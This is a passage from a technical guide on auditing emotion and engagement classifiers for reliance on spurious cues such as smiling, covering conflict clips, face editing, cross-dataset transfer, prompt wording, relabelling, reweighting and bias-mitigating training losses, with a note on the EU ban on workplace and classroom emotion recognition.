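Conflict clips can also be harder for reasons unrelated to the conflict. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of happy people and 50% of frightened people, whether or not their cues conflict. If 80% of the ordinary clips and 20% of the conflict clips show happy people, and the rest show frightened people, the classifier will score 82% on the ordinary clips and 58% on the conflict clips. Comparing clips within each emotion removes this gap.

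*Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) controlled for the emotion in this way when testing newer models on conflicts between words and tone of voice. Jing and Laban estimated valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a speaker seems) once from the words and once from the sound. They converted the distance between the two estimates into a probability of conflict, which had a rank correlation of 0.65 with people's judgements. In scripted emotional sentences, a television comedy and online opinion videos, a higher probability of conflict was associated with more errors whenever the model received the audio.

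By contrast, ordinary classifiers trained on the same valence, arousal and dominance estimates did, if anything, better when words and voice disagreed, so the conflict clips were not simply harder for every kind of model. Results for transcript-only models were inconsistent. On one collection, the link between conflict and errors reversed when Jing and Laban switched to a different transcript-only model. An auditor should therefore use the same model before and after removing a cue, because otherwise a difference between models may look like an effect of the cue.

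For an interest classifier, a team can use self-reports to identify the conflict clips. It needs a fair number of them, because a score of 50% on 100 independent clips is compatible with a true value from about 40% to 60%. Clips of the same person add less information than independent clips.

### Testing many properties at once

An auditor with several suspects can run the simple comparison for each one while holding the true emotion fixed. Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Properties*, did this with 8,952 images of 36 healthy people and 36 patients with facial palsy, which weakens one side of the face. They asked participants to imitate set emotions, so the labels did not depend on annotators. They tested whether

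score ⟂ property | emotion,

meaning that a classifier's score is unrelated to the property among images of the same emotion. Chen and Joo's test for annotation bias has the same form, but it uses annotators' labels instead of a classifier's scores.

The researchers tested 12 properties, including age, gender and facial symmetry, for each of seven outputs, giving 84 combinations per classifier. One classifier's scores depended on the property in 73 combinations (87%), and the other's in 70 (83%). (The paper reports higher percentages because it divides by 80.) These counts don't measure the strength of the links the researchers detected.

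The researchers came close to running an experiment on one of the properties, because they filmed the healthy participants with and without electrodes on their faces. The electrodes reduced the first classifier's average accuracy from 58% to 34% and the second's from 73% to 45%. The first classifier recognised almost no disgust, fear or sadness when people wore electrodes, yet its accuracy for surprise rose from 66% to 98%, probably because it classified many other faces as surprised. An auditor who checked only surprise would have concluded that electrodes improved accuracy.

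The researchers also used software to remove the electrodes from the images, but accuracy recovered only to 46% and 57%. The software may have left traces, or the electrodes may have changed how people moved their faces. Editing a smile can fail in the same two ways. The edited picture may look unnatural, and a real smile also changes other parts of the face. Raised cheeks narrow the eyes, for example, so removing only the lip movement leaves part of the smile.

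### Editing the face

The researchers had filmed the patients and the healthy people with different cameras, which further weakened the comparison between them. In *Facing Asymmetry* (2024), Büchner, Penzel and colleagues used synthetic faces to separate the effect of symmetry from such differences. They created 200 artificial people with a 3D face model that has separate settings for identity, expression, head position and lighting. For each of 17 classifiers, they adjusted the expression until the classifier recognised the intended emotion. They then reduced the movement of one side of the face in ten steps, from a fully symmetrical expression to one in which that side stayed still.

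The impact score was the average slope of the classifier's output as symmetry increased:

impact = average of ∂(output) / ∂(symmetry).

A classifier that ignored symmetry would score about zero. All 17 classifiers scored above zero for all six emotions. For happiness, one step towards symmetry raised the output by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the outputs across the symmetry levels and recalculated the score many times.

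This is stronger evidence than the comparison of photographs, but the edit changed more than symmetry. Keeping one side of the face still also reduces the total movement, so a classifier that measured only the total amount of smiling would also score symmetrical faces higher. To separate the two effects, an auditor could compare a full smile on one side with a half-strength smile on both.

The same 3D model could raise and lower the lip corners while keeping gaze and head position fixed. But synthetic faces look different from the classifiers' training images, so the effect may differ in real video.

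Editing real photographs avoids this problem but creates others. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) tested a smile classifier on generated faces and found that changing several characteristics other than the smile affected its output. Current models can edit real photographs by following written instructions. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) prompts an editor to change a person's apparent race and gender but leave the expression, pose, clothing and background alone. A test of whether a classifier relies on smiles would instead change the expression and keep everything else the same.

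Image-editing models do not always change only what they are asked to change. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six models on about a million images and found an average of 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. For instance, a model asked to change a hairstyle might also change the hair colour. The models made more unrequested changes to the faces of men and older people, so an audit based on such edits could find a false difference between groups. The study did not test edits to facial expressions because the results are hard to evaluate.

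*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that one method of editing smiles often produces glowing teeth and plastic-looking skin. Generating new smiling faces is no safer, because a generator that learns only from smiling faces can also reproduce other attributes that may accompany smiling. *DoubleGen* (2025) considers 31 such attributes in CelebA.

Several checks make the result of an edit easier to trust:

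- Run each clip through the editor without changing the expression, and measure how much the score moves. If removing smiles lowers the average score by 0.48 and this empty edit lowers it by 0.05, the smile probably accounts for about 0.43.
- Have a trained coder compare gaze, eyebrows and head position before and after the edit.
- Add smiles as well as removing them. Editing faults that lower every score would then work against one of the two effects.
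- Apply the edit to every frame of a video, since a smile that flickers is a new cue.

### Moving the classifier to new recordings

A cue may also change when a team uses a classifier with different people. The yearly MultiMediate challenge tests engagement models this way. Its main dataset, NoXi, contains video conversations between experts and novices in English, French and German, rated for engagement on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. In *MultiMediate '25*, Withanage Don, Funk and colleagues (2025) trained simple models on NoXi and tested them on four sets of recordings.

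| Input | NoXi | NoXi in Arabic, Italian, Indonesian and Spanish | Group discussions in German | Japanese and Chinese sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Voice | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Body position | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Facial measurements | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The video model's concordance correlation coefficient fell from 0.66 to 0.07 on NoXi-J, a separate dataset of Japanese and Chinese sessions. The model did not transfer, but the drop alone doesn't identify which cue failed. The model's input covered the whole picture, and body position alone predicted the NoXi ratings better than the facial measurements, which included action units. So there is little reason to assume that the model relied mainly on smiles.

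NoXi-J was also hard for this type of model. When the organisers trained a model on NoXi-J itself, with the same video features, it reached only 0.11 there. The drop from 0.66 to 0.07 therefore overstates how much the model lost because familiar cues stopped working. The ratings were still partly predictable, since the winning entry reached 0.58 on NoXi-J after training on both datasets.

Differences in labelling could explain part of the drop. The Arabic, Italian, Indonesian and Spanish sessions were in new languages but used the original annotation protocol, and the video model still scored 0.50 on them. The organisers mention that NoXi-J differs from NoXi in language, culture, recording and annotation. *Generalizable Engagement Estimation in Conversation via Domain Prompting and Parallel Attention* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that NoXi ratings vary continuously, while NoXi-J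 ratings stay level and then jump. That difference probably comes from how annotators entered their ratings, because people's engagement is unlikely to change in steps in one country and smoothly in another.

The score itself is sensitive to rating habits. For predictions x and labels y, with means μ, standard deviations σ and correlation ρ, it is

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / [σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²].

Suppose predictions follow every rise and fall in the new annotators' ratings, but the ratings are 0.2 higher than the predictions throughout. If the predictions and ratings each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the concordance correlation coefficient drops from 1 to 0.33. An auditor should therefore also report the ordinary correlation and the two means.

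Yu and colleagues, who submitted the winning entry, gave their model a learned code for the dataset each recording came from. In a separate comparison on validation data, adding the code raised the score on NoXi-J from 0.67 to 0.71. The code may have helped the model adapt to cultural differences in behaviour, but it could also have helped it imitate each group of annotators, and either would raise the competition score.

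*Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture* (Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best 2026 entries reached 0.82 on NoXi and 0.66 on NoXi-J. These scores do not test transfer to an unfamiliar culture, because the teams could train on both datasets. The organisers' own video model scored 0.22 on NoXi-J, but this time they had trained it on that dataset.

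The 2026 challenge added recordings of children playing with each other or with a robot, labelled for the type of play and social contact. The team with the best average on the adult conversations, 0.74, did poorly on the children's sessions, with an average kappa of 0.22 compared with 0.52 for the overall winner. But the ages, activities and label categories all changed together, so this comparison can't isolate a cue either.

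A team could separate culture from labelling style by asking both groups of annotators to label both sets of recordings. If a model does badly on Japanese sessions when scored against the Japanese team's labels but well against the European team's, labelling style is the more likely cause. If it does badly against both, the cause is more likely to be the behaviour or the recording conditions. Editing smiles in both sets would then show whether they affect the model's predictions.

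A classifier can rely on a spurious cue even if its agreement with the labels drops only slightly at a new site. Suppose we move the invented classifier that uses both cues to a site with the same mix of people but perfectly accurate labels. Its agreement with the labels falls only from 77% to 75%, although it relies on smiles as much as before.

### Changing the prompt

The wording of a prompt can change a vision-language model's prediction even when the image stays the same. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (Goyal, Shah and Rao, 2026) tested this on single frames from 300 DAiSEE clips and on 1,168 whole-classroom pictures. One prompt only listed four engagement levels, another described typical behaviour at each level, and a third had the model describe behaviour and posture before choosing a level.

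| Model and images | Levels only | Behaviour described | Describe first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, individual students | 5.3% | 15.7% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o, individual students | 27.7% | 32.3% | 36.0%, mostly refusals |
| LLaVA, classrooms | 7.4% | 49.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o, classrooms | 39.1% | 67.9% | 51.8% |

LLaVA's accuracy on individual students rose from 5.3% to 39.0%, but always choosing the most common level would have scored 35.3%. When asked to describe individual students first, GPT-4o refused 98% of the requests. The researchers counted each refusal as "engaged", the second-highest level, which happened to be correct for about a third of the images.

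GPT-4o's accuracy on classrooms rose by 29 points with the second prompt, but part of this gain probably came from giving it the annotation convention. The researchers had calculated the labels from behaviour, giving the lowest score for using a phone or bowing the head, a middle score for reading or writing, and the highest for raising a hand, and the prompt listed the same behaviours at the same levels. If a convention counted smiles as engagement, a matching prompt could raise accuracy in the same way.

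Wang, Yang and Chen (2025), in *Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students' Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions*, used a prompt that defined a happy student as one who is "smiling, laughing, or showing signs of enjoyment". On 5,000 images of students watching lessons, two models reached F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.83 for happiness, but only 0.04 and 0.01 for distraction. The prompt also defined distraction, for example as looking away from the screen, so the low distraction scores were not simply due to a missing definition. The researchers tried only one wording, so the effect of mentioning smiles remains unknown.

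A team can measure that effect by changing one phrase in the prompt and running both versions on the same clips. It should run each version several times, because some models give different answers to the same question. Goyal and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs of the same prompt for only 68% of the student images. The team should then compare the results for smilers and non-smilers. If deleting "seems to be enjoying themselves" lowers the share of smilers rated as interested by 20 percentage points and the share of non-smilers by two, the phrase was making the model treat smiles as a sign of interest.

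## Correcting the labels and the data

The right repair depends on how smiles came to predict the label. A team that finds several faults should fix the labeling instructions first, because new labels collected under faulty instructions will have the same fault.

| Fault | Repair | What the repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions count smiles as interest | Rewrite them and label again | Annotators' time |
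| Annotators favour smilers by habit | Self-reports, or relabelling within matched groups | A measure of interest or attention that doesn't come from the annotators |
| The recordings pair smiles with interest | Record conflict clips, or reweight | Some clips that break the link |
| The face reveals too little | Narrow the claim, or don't deploy | Users who accept a more modest output |

### Rewriting the instructions

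The invented team would delete "or seem to be enjoying themselves" from its rule and give pleasantness its own scale. An annotator who notices a smile and has nowhere else to record it may rate interest higher because of it. Engagement was the only one of DAiSEE's four scales on which annotators could record a smile as something positive.

Annotators given separate scales may still let one rating influence another. A team can test the new form by giving it to half the annotators and the old form to the other half, then comparing the gap between smilers and non-smilers in the two sets of labels. In the invented dataset, the old labels have a gap of 48 points. About 200 clips, half of them showing smilers, would usually be enough to detect a drop to 24 points.

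Self-reports avoid observers' habits as long as observers can't overrule them. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (Vedernikov, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets, including PAFE, in which fifteen students watched an online lecture and reported every 40 seconds whether they were focused. Experts then reviewed the reports and removed mismatches involving drowsiness. This probably caught some careless answers, but it also let observers' impressions decide which self-reports counted. If experts did the same for people who reported interest without looking pleased, the labels would again tie interest to looking pleased.

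A team may prefer to collect self-reports for only some clips, because prompting someone every 40 seconds means 60 interruptions in a 40-minute lesson. In a random sample of 200 clips from the invented dataset, about 50 would show people who are smiling but uninterested. That is enough to estimate how often annotators mislabel them (64% of the time) to within about 13 percentage points.

### Keeping every annotator's rating

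Before paying for new labels, a team should look at the individual ratings behind the old ones. Suppose five annotators label each clip. Three rate everyone who smiles as interested and everyone else as not interested, while the other two correctly judge interest by attention. The majority label then always matches the smile, and a dataset that stores only that label loses the two better annotators' ratings. By comparing the individual ratings with a sample of self-reports, the team would find that three annotators are right half the time and two are always right.

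A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each level. In *Harnessing Label Uncertainty to Improve Modeling*, Aung and Whitehill compared soft labels with hard labels, which they made by averaging the ratings and rounding to the nearest level. They used 10,698 images of 20 students, rated for engagement from 1 to 4. Of the seven people who rated one face, four chose level 1, one chose level 3 and two chose level 4. The average is 2.14, so the hard label was 2, which nobody had chosen.

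The researchers trained the same network on hard labels and on soft labels, then tested both versions on students who were not in the training data. Soft labels reduced the average penalty from 1.17 to 0.94, even when both versions were scored against hard labels. The correlation between predicted and average engagement rose from 0.54 to 0.58. The rise in accuracy from 56.4% to 57.5% was not statistically significant.

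Aung and Whitehill attribute the improvement to less overconfidence. With hard labels, the penalty on unseen students began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data, while with soft labels it was still falling after 45. They also tried label smoothing, which moves a small fixed share of every label to the other levels whether or not raters disagreed. Label smoothing gave a correlation of 0.55, so real disagreement among raters seems to help more than artificially added uncertainty. But the tests compared only four groups of five students, and most images had just three raters.

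Soft labels do not remove a bias that annotators share. If many annotators had rated each invented clip, an uninterested person who is smiling would have a soft label of about 0.64 and an interested person who isn't smiling only 0.56, so no threshold could separate the interested from the uninterested.

### Relabelling

The most direct way to correct old labels is to have people label the clips again under better instructions. A team that can't relabel every clip should start with smiling clips labeled interested and unsmiling clips labeled not interested, which it can find without knowing who was actually interested. In the invented dataset, 740 of the 1,000 clips fit this description, and they contain 270 of the 300 wrong labels. But if reviewers see only these clips, every label they change, rightly or wrongly, weakens the link between smiling and being labeled interested. The team should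 therefore mix in some of the other clips and hide the old labels from reviewers.

Chen and Joo corrected labels statistically, without re-examining any faces. For each combination of AU6 and AU12 in ExpW, they calculated the share of faces labelled "happy". They then changed the labels of randomly chosen men from "not happy" to "happy", and did the reverse for women, until both genders had the same share.

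They trained one network on the original labels and another on the altered ones, and tested both on photographs from the Chicago Face Database in which 36.3% of each gender were happy. The network trained on the original labels classified 39.2% of women and 33.4% of men as happy, a gap of 0.057. The network trained on the altered labels classified 36.6% of women and 36.0% of men as happy, a gap of 0.005.

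Relabelling may not explain all of the improvement, because the second network also trained on equal numbers of men and women with each combination of action units. The gap also varies from run to run. When Chen and Joo trained the same type of network five times on random samples of the original data, the gap averaged 0.059 ± 0.035. One run of each version therefore gives only a rough estimate of the effect.

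In the invented dataset, annotators labelled 240 smilers and 140 non-smilers "interested" among attentive people, and both counts would become 190. Among inattentive people, the counts of 160 smilers and 20 non-smilers would both become 90. The team would change 240 labels, correcting 120 and making another 120 wrong, so the number of wrong labels would stay at 300. But the errors would no longer depend on smiling, so the classifier that best predicts the new labels would rely on attention and classify everyone correctly.

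Labels altered in this way are useful only for training, so the team should keep the originals and never treat an altered label as a fact about a person. Chen and Joo call the method intrusive and say it may have legal implications, since it amounts to training on falsified data. The method also depends on the measure used for matching. If smiling and interest are really related and the attention measure is imprecise, equalising the labels removes some real differences.

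### Filtering labels with a vision-language model

Some researchers use a model to decide which labels to trust. Vedernikov and colleagues gave frames from each clip to InternVL2, an openly available vision-language model, and asked it 15 yes-or-no questions about gaze, facial expression, posture and distractions. InternVL2 then rated the person's engagement. The researchers called a clip "accepted" if this rating matched the dataset's label and "rejected" otherwise.

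The researchers then tested TCCT-Net, a conventional engagement classifier, on both groups. In EngageNet, it correctly classified about 82% of accepted clips and 58% of rejected clips. In PAFE, the figures were 96% and 18%. They interpret the difference as sensitivity to noisy labels.

Two models that rely on the same cues would produce the same pattern even if every label were correct. PAFE has only two labels here, so whenever TCCT-Net got a rejected clip wrong, it gave the same answer as InternVL2. The two models agreed on about 92% of the clips but matched the labels on only 75% and 71%. Either many labels are wrong or the models make the same mistakes. Since PAFE's labels started as self-reports, discarding the rejected clips could mean trusting how a student looks over what the student reported.

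A test with people did not support the filter either. Ten people with experience in emotion research labelled 50 EngageNet clips. They matched the dataset's labels on 42% of the clips the filter accepted and 50.5% of those it rejected. If the filter selected more reliable labels, agreement should have been higher on the accepted clips. The sample is too small to show that it selects less reliable labels.

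The filter can also introduce its own conventions about what counts as engagement. One question asks whether the student looks uninterested or bored, and another asks whether the student appears "to like or enjoy the content being presented". A student who concentrates on a difficult problem with a blank face could be marked as disengaged on both. The researchers tried shorter lists, and InternVL2 matched 36% of EngageNet's labels with three questions and 51% with all 15, but they did not try removing only the enjoyment question. A closer match would not show that the filter avoids treating enjoyment as engagement, because the annotators may do the same.

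Many clips labelled "highly engaged" showed people watching quietly with a steady gaze and little facial movement, and the finished classifier tended to rate these clips one level lower. It also consistently underestimated the engagement of some people with inexpressive faces. These errors may have other causes, but they are what one would expect from a convention that favours expressive faces.

In the worst case, a filter makes the labels less accurate. A filter that only detected smiles would accept 740 of the invented clips and reject 260, but only 64% of the accepted clips have the right label, compared with 88% of the rejected ones. A smile classifier would then match every accepted label and none of the rejected ones, which might look like proof that the filter had worked.

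Vedernikov and colleagues used InternVL2's ratings more cautiously in training. They kept the human label if the two ratings agreed or differed by at least two levels, since they took large differences to be InternVL2's mistakes. If the ratings were one level apart, they used a soft label that gave weight α to the human rating and 1 − α to InternVL2's. With α = 0.7, for example, a clip that the human rated "highly engaged" and InternVL2 rated "engaged" would be labeled 70% "highly engaged" and 30% "engaged". This limits InternVL2's influence, but the error that affected quiet viewers was also one level.

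On EngageNet, the method improved accuracy for three of six sets of features, by at most 1.2 points, and slightly reduced it for the other three. The gains looked much larger on DREAMS, where people had rated their own engagement. With gaze and head position as inputs, the average F1, weighted by class size, rose from 0.185 to 0.434. But without the method, TCCT-Net scored exactly 0.185 with four different sets of features, which suggests that it gave every clip the same label. Much of the gain may therefore come from fixing failed training runs.

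Before using a filter, a team can check that it accepts smilers and non-smilers equally often among people who reported interest and whom annotators labelled "interested".

### Showing annotators a suggestion

A model can also suggest a rating and leave the decision to a person. Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation*, studied how people respond to such suggestions. They trained a model on DAiSEE to estimate engagement as a percentage, and participants could accept or correct its estimates. There were three conditions:

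- Thirty-three people saw the unaltered estimates.
- Twenty-nine of them later saw inverted estimates, in which x became |100 − x|, so that 90% turned into 10%.
- The same 29 also saw unaltered estimates after hearing that the model had performed poorly in the past.

People mostly agreed with the unaltered estimates and made small changes, but they rejected most of the inverted ones and made large corrections. After the warning, they corrected unaltered estimates more than without it, and their ratings tended to be higher than the model's. What annotators hear about a model may therefore affect the labels they produce with its help. However, the first condition used open-ended questions and the other two used puzzles, which could account for some of the change.

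The experiment does not show that people would catch a bias towards smiles. A rating of 10% for an engaged person is obviously wrong, but a somewhat inflated rating for a smiling person looks plausible. The experiment also had no condition without suggestions, so the estimates' influence on the final ratings is unknown.

Model-suggested labels can reinforce a spurious cue even if annotators accept only some of them without checking. Suppose annotators working alone would label 30% of uninterested smilers "interested". If a model suggests "interested" for all of the uninterested smilers, and annotators accept 40% of the suggestions without checking and judge the rest as they would alone, the share rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58%. To prevent this, a team can have annotators enter their own rating before they see the suggestion. To detect it, the team can withhold suggestions for a random subset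 of clips and check whether the gap in "interested" labels between smilers and non-smilers is smaller there.

### Recording conflict clips

If the choice of recordings caused the problem, the team needs different recordings. In the comedy and briefing example, it would look for bored people at the comedy evening and interested people at the briefing. It could also create conflict clips by showing people an absorbing but sad documentary, or by filming them listening politely to a dull speaker.

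New clips can also counteract annotation bias if their labels come from a better source. The classifier that best predicts the invented labels misjudges uninterested smilers because 160 of the 250 are labelled "interested". If the team adds 71 clips of uninterested smilers, correctly labelled from self-reports, "not interested" becomes the majority label by 161 to 160. If the old annotators label the new clips instead, they will again mislabel about 64% of them, and adding more clips won't help.

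If the team adds clips of bored people smiling, it should also add clips of interested people not smiling, or smiling will become a sign of boredom in the dataset. It should film the new clips in the same rooms and with the same cameras as the old ones. Otherwise, a model could learn to recognise the new recordings instead of learning to ignore smiles.

### Reweighting the clips

Reweighting changes how much each existing clip counts in training, by multiplying its penalty by a weight. Subramanya and colleagues used the formula

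w = N / (k × n)

to balance the classes in DAiSEE, where N is the number of clips, k the number of classes and n the number of clips in the class. Balancing classes alone would not solve the invented team's problem, because uninterested smilers would still have a 58% chance of the label "interested". The team has to balance the four combinations of label and smile:

| Group | Clips | Weight |
|---|---|---|
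| Smiling, labelled interested | 400 | 0.63 |
| Smiling, labelled not interested | 100 | 2.50 |
| Not smiling, labelled interested | 160 | 1.56 |
| Not smiling, labelled not interested | 340 | 0.74 |

Each group now has the same total weight, and the best classifier's probabilities for "interested" change as follows:

| People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interested, smiling | 0.96 | 0.86 |
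| Interested, not smiling | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Not interested, smiling | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Not interested, not smiling | 0.08 | 0.16 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now follows the attention cue and classifies everyone correctly. Smiles still raise the predicted probability by about 0.14 on average, down from 0.48. The weights make the label equally common among smilers and non-smilers overall, but annotators still favoured smilers among equally attentive people.

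To remove the rest of the effect, the team can weight each clip by

P(label | attention) / P(label | attention, smile).

After reweighting, the probability of an "interested" label is 0.76 for attentive people and 0.36 for inattentive people, whether or not they smile. Relabelling within matched groups gives the same probabilities, but reweighting changes no labels. Its drawback is that some clips count far more than others. For instance, the ten attentive smilers labelled "not interested" each get a weight of 0.24 / 0.04 = 6, although all ten labels are wrong. Chen and Joo mention a related scheme by Jiang and Nachum, which can correct biased labels under certain assumptions about how those labels relate to the true ones.

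For composition bias, the team should balance the data on whatever factor linked the cue to the label. In the comedy and briefing example, giving equal weight to the four combinations of setting and label breaks the link between setting and interest. It also breaks the link between smiling and interest, so interested people make up exactly half of the smilers by weight.

Reweighting fails if smiles fully determine the labels. If annotators label every smiler "interested" and everyone else "not interested", two of the four groups have no clips to reweight. Reweighting is also unreliable when a group is nearly empty. If only five of the 1,000 clips show smilers labelled "not interested", each gets a weight of 50, and together they make up a quarter of the training weight. If all five show the same person, the model might learn that person's face.

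If smiling is related to interest, reweighting discards useful information. Suppose 70% of smilers and 30% of non-smilers are interested, every label is correct, and the attention cue is right 65% of the time in every group. The best classifier then relies on smiles and is right about 70% of people. After the team reweights the four groups to count equally, the best classifier relies on attention and is right about 65%. Losing those five points makes sense if the team expects to use the classifier where smiling may be unrelated to interest, because the accuracy of a classifier that relies on smiles could drop to 50% there.

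### Narrowing the claim

When no repair works well enough, a team can still report what the classifier measures. A trained coder can check "smiled for 12 of the 40 minutes" against the recording, but not "30% interested". If the model predicts observers' ratings, its output should be called "rated as engaged by observers", with a note on who the observers were. The display and the advice to users have to change along with the name.

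In the European Union, renaming the output may not make a product legal. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education took effect in February 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the law and has been in force since 27 July 2026, left the ban unchanged. The ban covers inferences from biometric data such as facial images, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to hiring, but allow detecting a smile unless someone uses it to identify or infer an emotion. The guidelines also treat attitudes as emotions, so that developers can't avoid the ban by changing their terminology. The law's examples of emotions don't include interest, but the list is not exhaustive. The German regulator's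 guidance, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, gives monitoring the attention of students or teachers as an example of what the ban covers. Outside work and education, emotion recognition counts as high-risk, and the amendment postponed the main duties for such systems to 2 December 2027.

Even where the law permits a classifier, a team may decide not to deploy it. Before seeing the results, the team should set the performance it requires, measured against self-reports and scored separately for interested viewers who don't smile and uninterested viewers who do. If the repaired classifier still fails for either group, the team would probably learn more about viewers' interest by asking them one question after each video.

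## Training the classifier to rely less on the cue

A team that can't replace its labels can still change how the classifier learns from them. Several methods add a second penalty to the usual one:

L = L(labels) + λ × L(extra).

The first term grows when the classifier disagrees with the annotators, and the second grows when the classifier has a property the team wants to avoid. A larger λ means giving up more agreement with the labels. The methods differ most in what the team has to know about the cue.

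| Method | What the team must know | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet training | A measure of the behaviour that should count, for every training clip | The classifier learns the measure's errors |
| Separating the weights | A detector for the cue | Related features can stand in for the cue |
| Age-aware training | Each person's approximate age | Results may get worse for other age groups |
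| Training for the worst group | Whether the cue is present in each training clip | Unreliable when a group has few clips |
| Retraining the last layer | The same, but only for a small extra set | Fails if the network never learned a valid cue |
| Attention supervision | Nothing | Can strengthen a cue that annotators favour |
| Named behaviours with context | A detector for each behaviour | Misses any behaviour that nobody named |

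### Pulling matching faces together

Chen and Joo wanted a classifier that treats faces with the same action units alike, whatever the person's gender. Their network turns each photograph X into a list of numbers f(X), which one can picture as a point in space. During training, the procedure picks sets of three faces. Two of them, Xᵢ and Xⱼ, have the same combination of AU6 and AU12, and Xₖ has a different one. The extra penalty is

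L(triplet) = Σ max(0, ‖f(Xᵢ) − f(Xⱼ)‖² − ‖f(Xᵢ) − f(Xₖ)‖² + α).

It reaches zero once the matching faces are closer together than the mismatched ones by at least the margin α.

Suppose Xᵢ is a smiling man labelled "not happy", Xⱼ is a smiling woman labelled "happy", and Xₖ is an unsmiling man labelled "not happy". Ordinary training tends to group the two men because they share a label. If the smiling man's squared distance is 4 from the woman and 1 from the other man, and the margin is 1, the penalty is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. Training lowers this penalty by moving the smiling man towards the woman and away from the other man. The action units are used only during training, so the finished classifier needs just the photograph.

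Chen and Joo compared this method with four standard ones. With each method, they trained a ResNet-50 network five times on 20,000 ExpW faces and a smaller network, MobileNetV2, five times on 8,000. The table gives the share of women classified as happy minus the share of men, on laboratory photographs in which equal shares of women and men were happy.

| Method | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
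| Ordinary training | 0.059 ± 0.035 | 0.079 ± 0.009 |
| Uniform confusion | 0.046 ± 0.008 | 0.085 ± 0.021 |
| Gradient projection | 0.036 ± 0.014 | 0.070 ± 0.036 |
| Domain discriminative | 0.076 ± 0.024 | 0.064 ± 0.029 |
| Domain independent | 0.029 ± 0.015 | 0.062 ± 0.035 |
| Triplet method | 0.006 ± 0.020 | 0.028 ± 0.029 |

The triplet method left the smallest average gap in both networks. Domain discriminative training widened the gap in the first network, and uniform confusion widened it in the second. Both increases were small compared with the variation between runs. Researchers developed many of these standard methods for composition bias, which may explain why they worked less well against biased labels.

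The average gap of 0.006 understates the gaps in individual runs, because gaps that favour men count as negative and cancel those that favour women. With a spread of 0.020, a typical run would still have a gap of nearly 0.02 in one direction or the other. Chen and Joo also chose each classifier's decision threshold to maximise accuracy on the test photographs, but they don't report that accuracy, so we don't know whether the method lowered it. For anger, the triplet method reduced the gap from 0.064 to 0.018, only slightly lower than the 0.021 from domain independent training.

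### When smiling is the unwanted cue

Triplet training depends on the accuracy of the measure used to match faces. If a detector wrongly marks some unsmiling men as smiling, the penalty pulls their faces towards those of real smilers, and the classifier learns to label these men happy. A smaller λ limits this error but leaves more of the annotators' bias in place.

For interest, matching on AU6 and AU12 would make the fault worse. Suppose the invented team used a very strong triplet penalty of this kind on its 1,000 clips. The network would place all smilers at one point and all non-smilers at another. It could then do no better than assign each point its share of "interested" labels, which is 80% for smilers and 32% for the rest. The network would then be a smile detector, and it would be right about half the people.

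If the team matches on the attention cue instead, the two points represent attentive and inattentive people. "Interested" makes up 76% of the labels for attentive people and 36% for inattentive people, so the classifier is right about everyone, even with the same labels and formula. The most useful matching pairs contain one person who smiles and one who doesn't.

A real attention measure may also be affected by smiling, since narrowed eyes could make it harder for software to tell where someone is looking. The team should rule this out before using the measure to build triplets.

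### Separating engagement from gender

DAiSEE's annotators most often rated women "very highly engaged" and men "highly engaged". Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-Task Model*, tried to stop a classifier from using gender to predict those ratings. They couldn't tell whether the women really were more engaged or the annotators had judged the two genders differently, and decided that a good classifier should give both the same distribution of ratings.

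Their network has a shared part that extracts features from an image and two branches, one for gender and one for engagement. They first trained the gender branch and froze it. DAiSEE alone produced a gender classifier with only about 60% accuracy, so they used another collection of more than 38,000 faces, which raised accuracy on DAiSEE's validation images to 81%. They then trained the engagement branch with the extra penalty

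L(extra) = ‖θ₁ · θ₂‖₁ / (‖θ₁‖₂ × ‖θ₂‖₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the first layer in each branch. The penalty is large when both branches use the shared features in the same way.

The correlation between the distributions of predictions for men and women rose from 0.897 to 0.999, but this measure is not very sensitive. Before the repair, the classifier rated 43% of women and 23% of men "very highly engaged", yet the correlation was already 0.897, partly because the classifier never predicted the two lowest levels.

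Accuracy fell from 54.9% to 48%, slightly below the 49% that always choosing the most common level would have scored. At the highest engagement level, the F1 score fell from 0.50 to 0.37 for women and rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 for men. The gap therefore narrowed mostly because the classifier agreed less with the labels for women. This could happen if the annotators had overrated women's engagement, but also if the classifier had become worse at recognising engaged women.

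To apply this design to smiles, a team would replace the gender branch with a smile branch. But two branches can have different weights and still respond to the same thing. Suppose one shared feature measures raised lip corners (AU12) and another measures raised cheeks (AU6). A smile branch with weights (1, 0) and an interest branch with weights (0, 1) have a penalty of zero, but if the two movements always occur together, both branches are detecting smiles.

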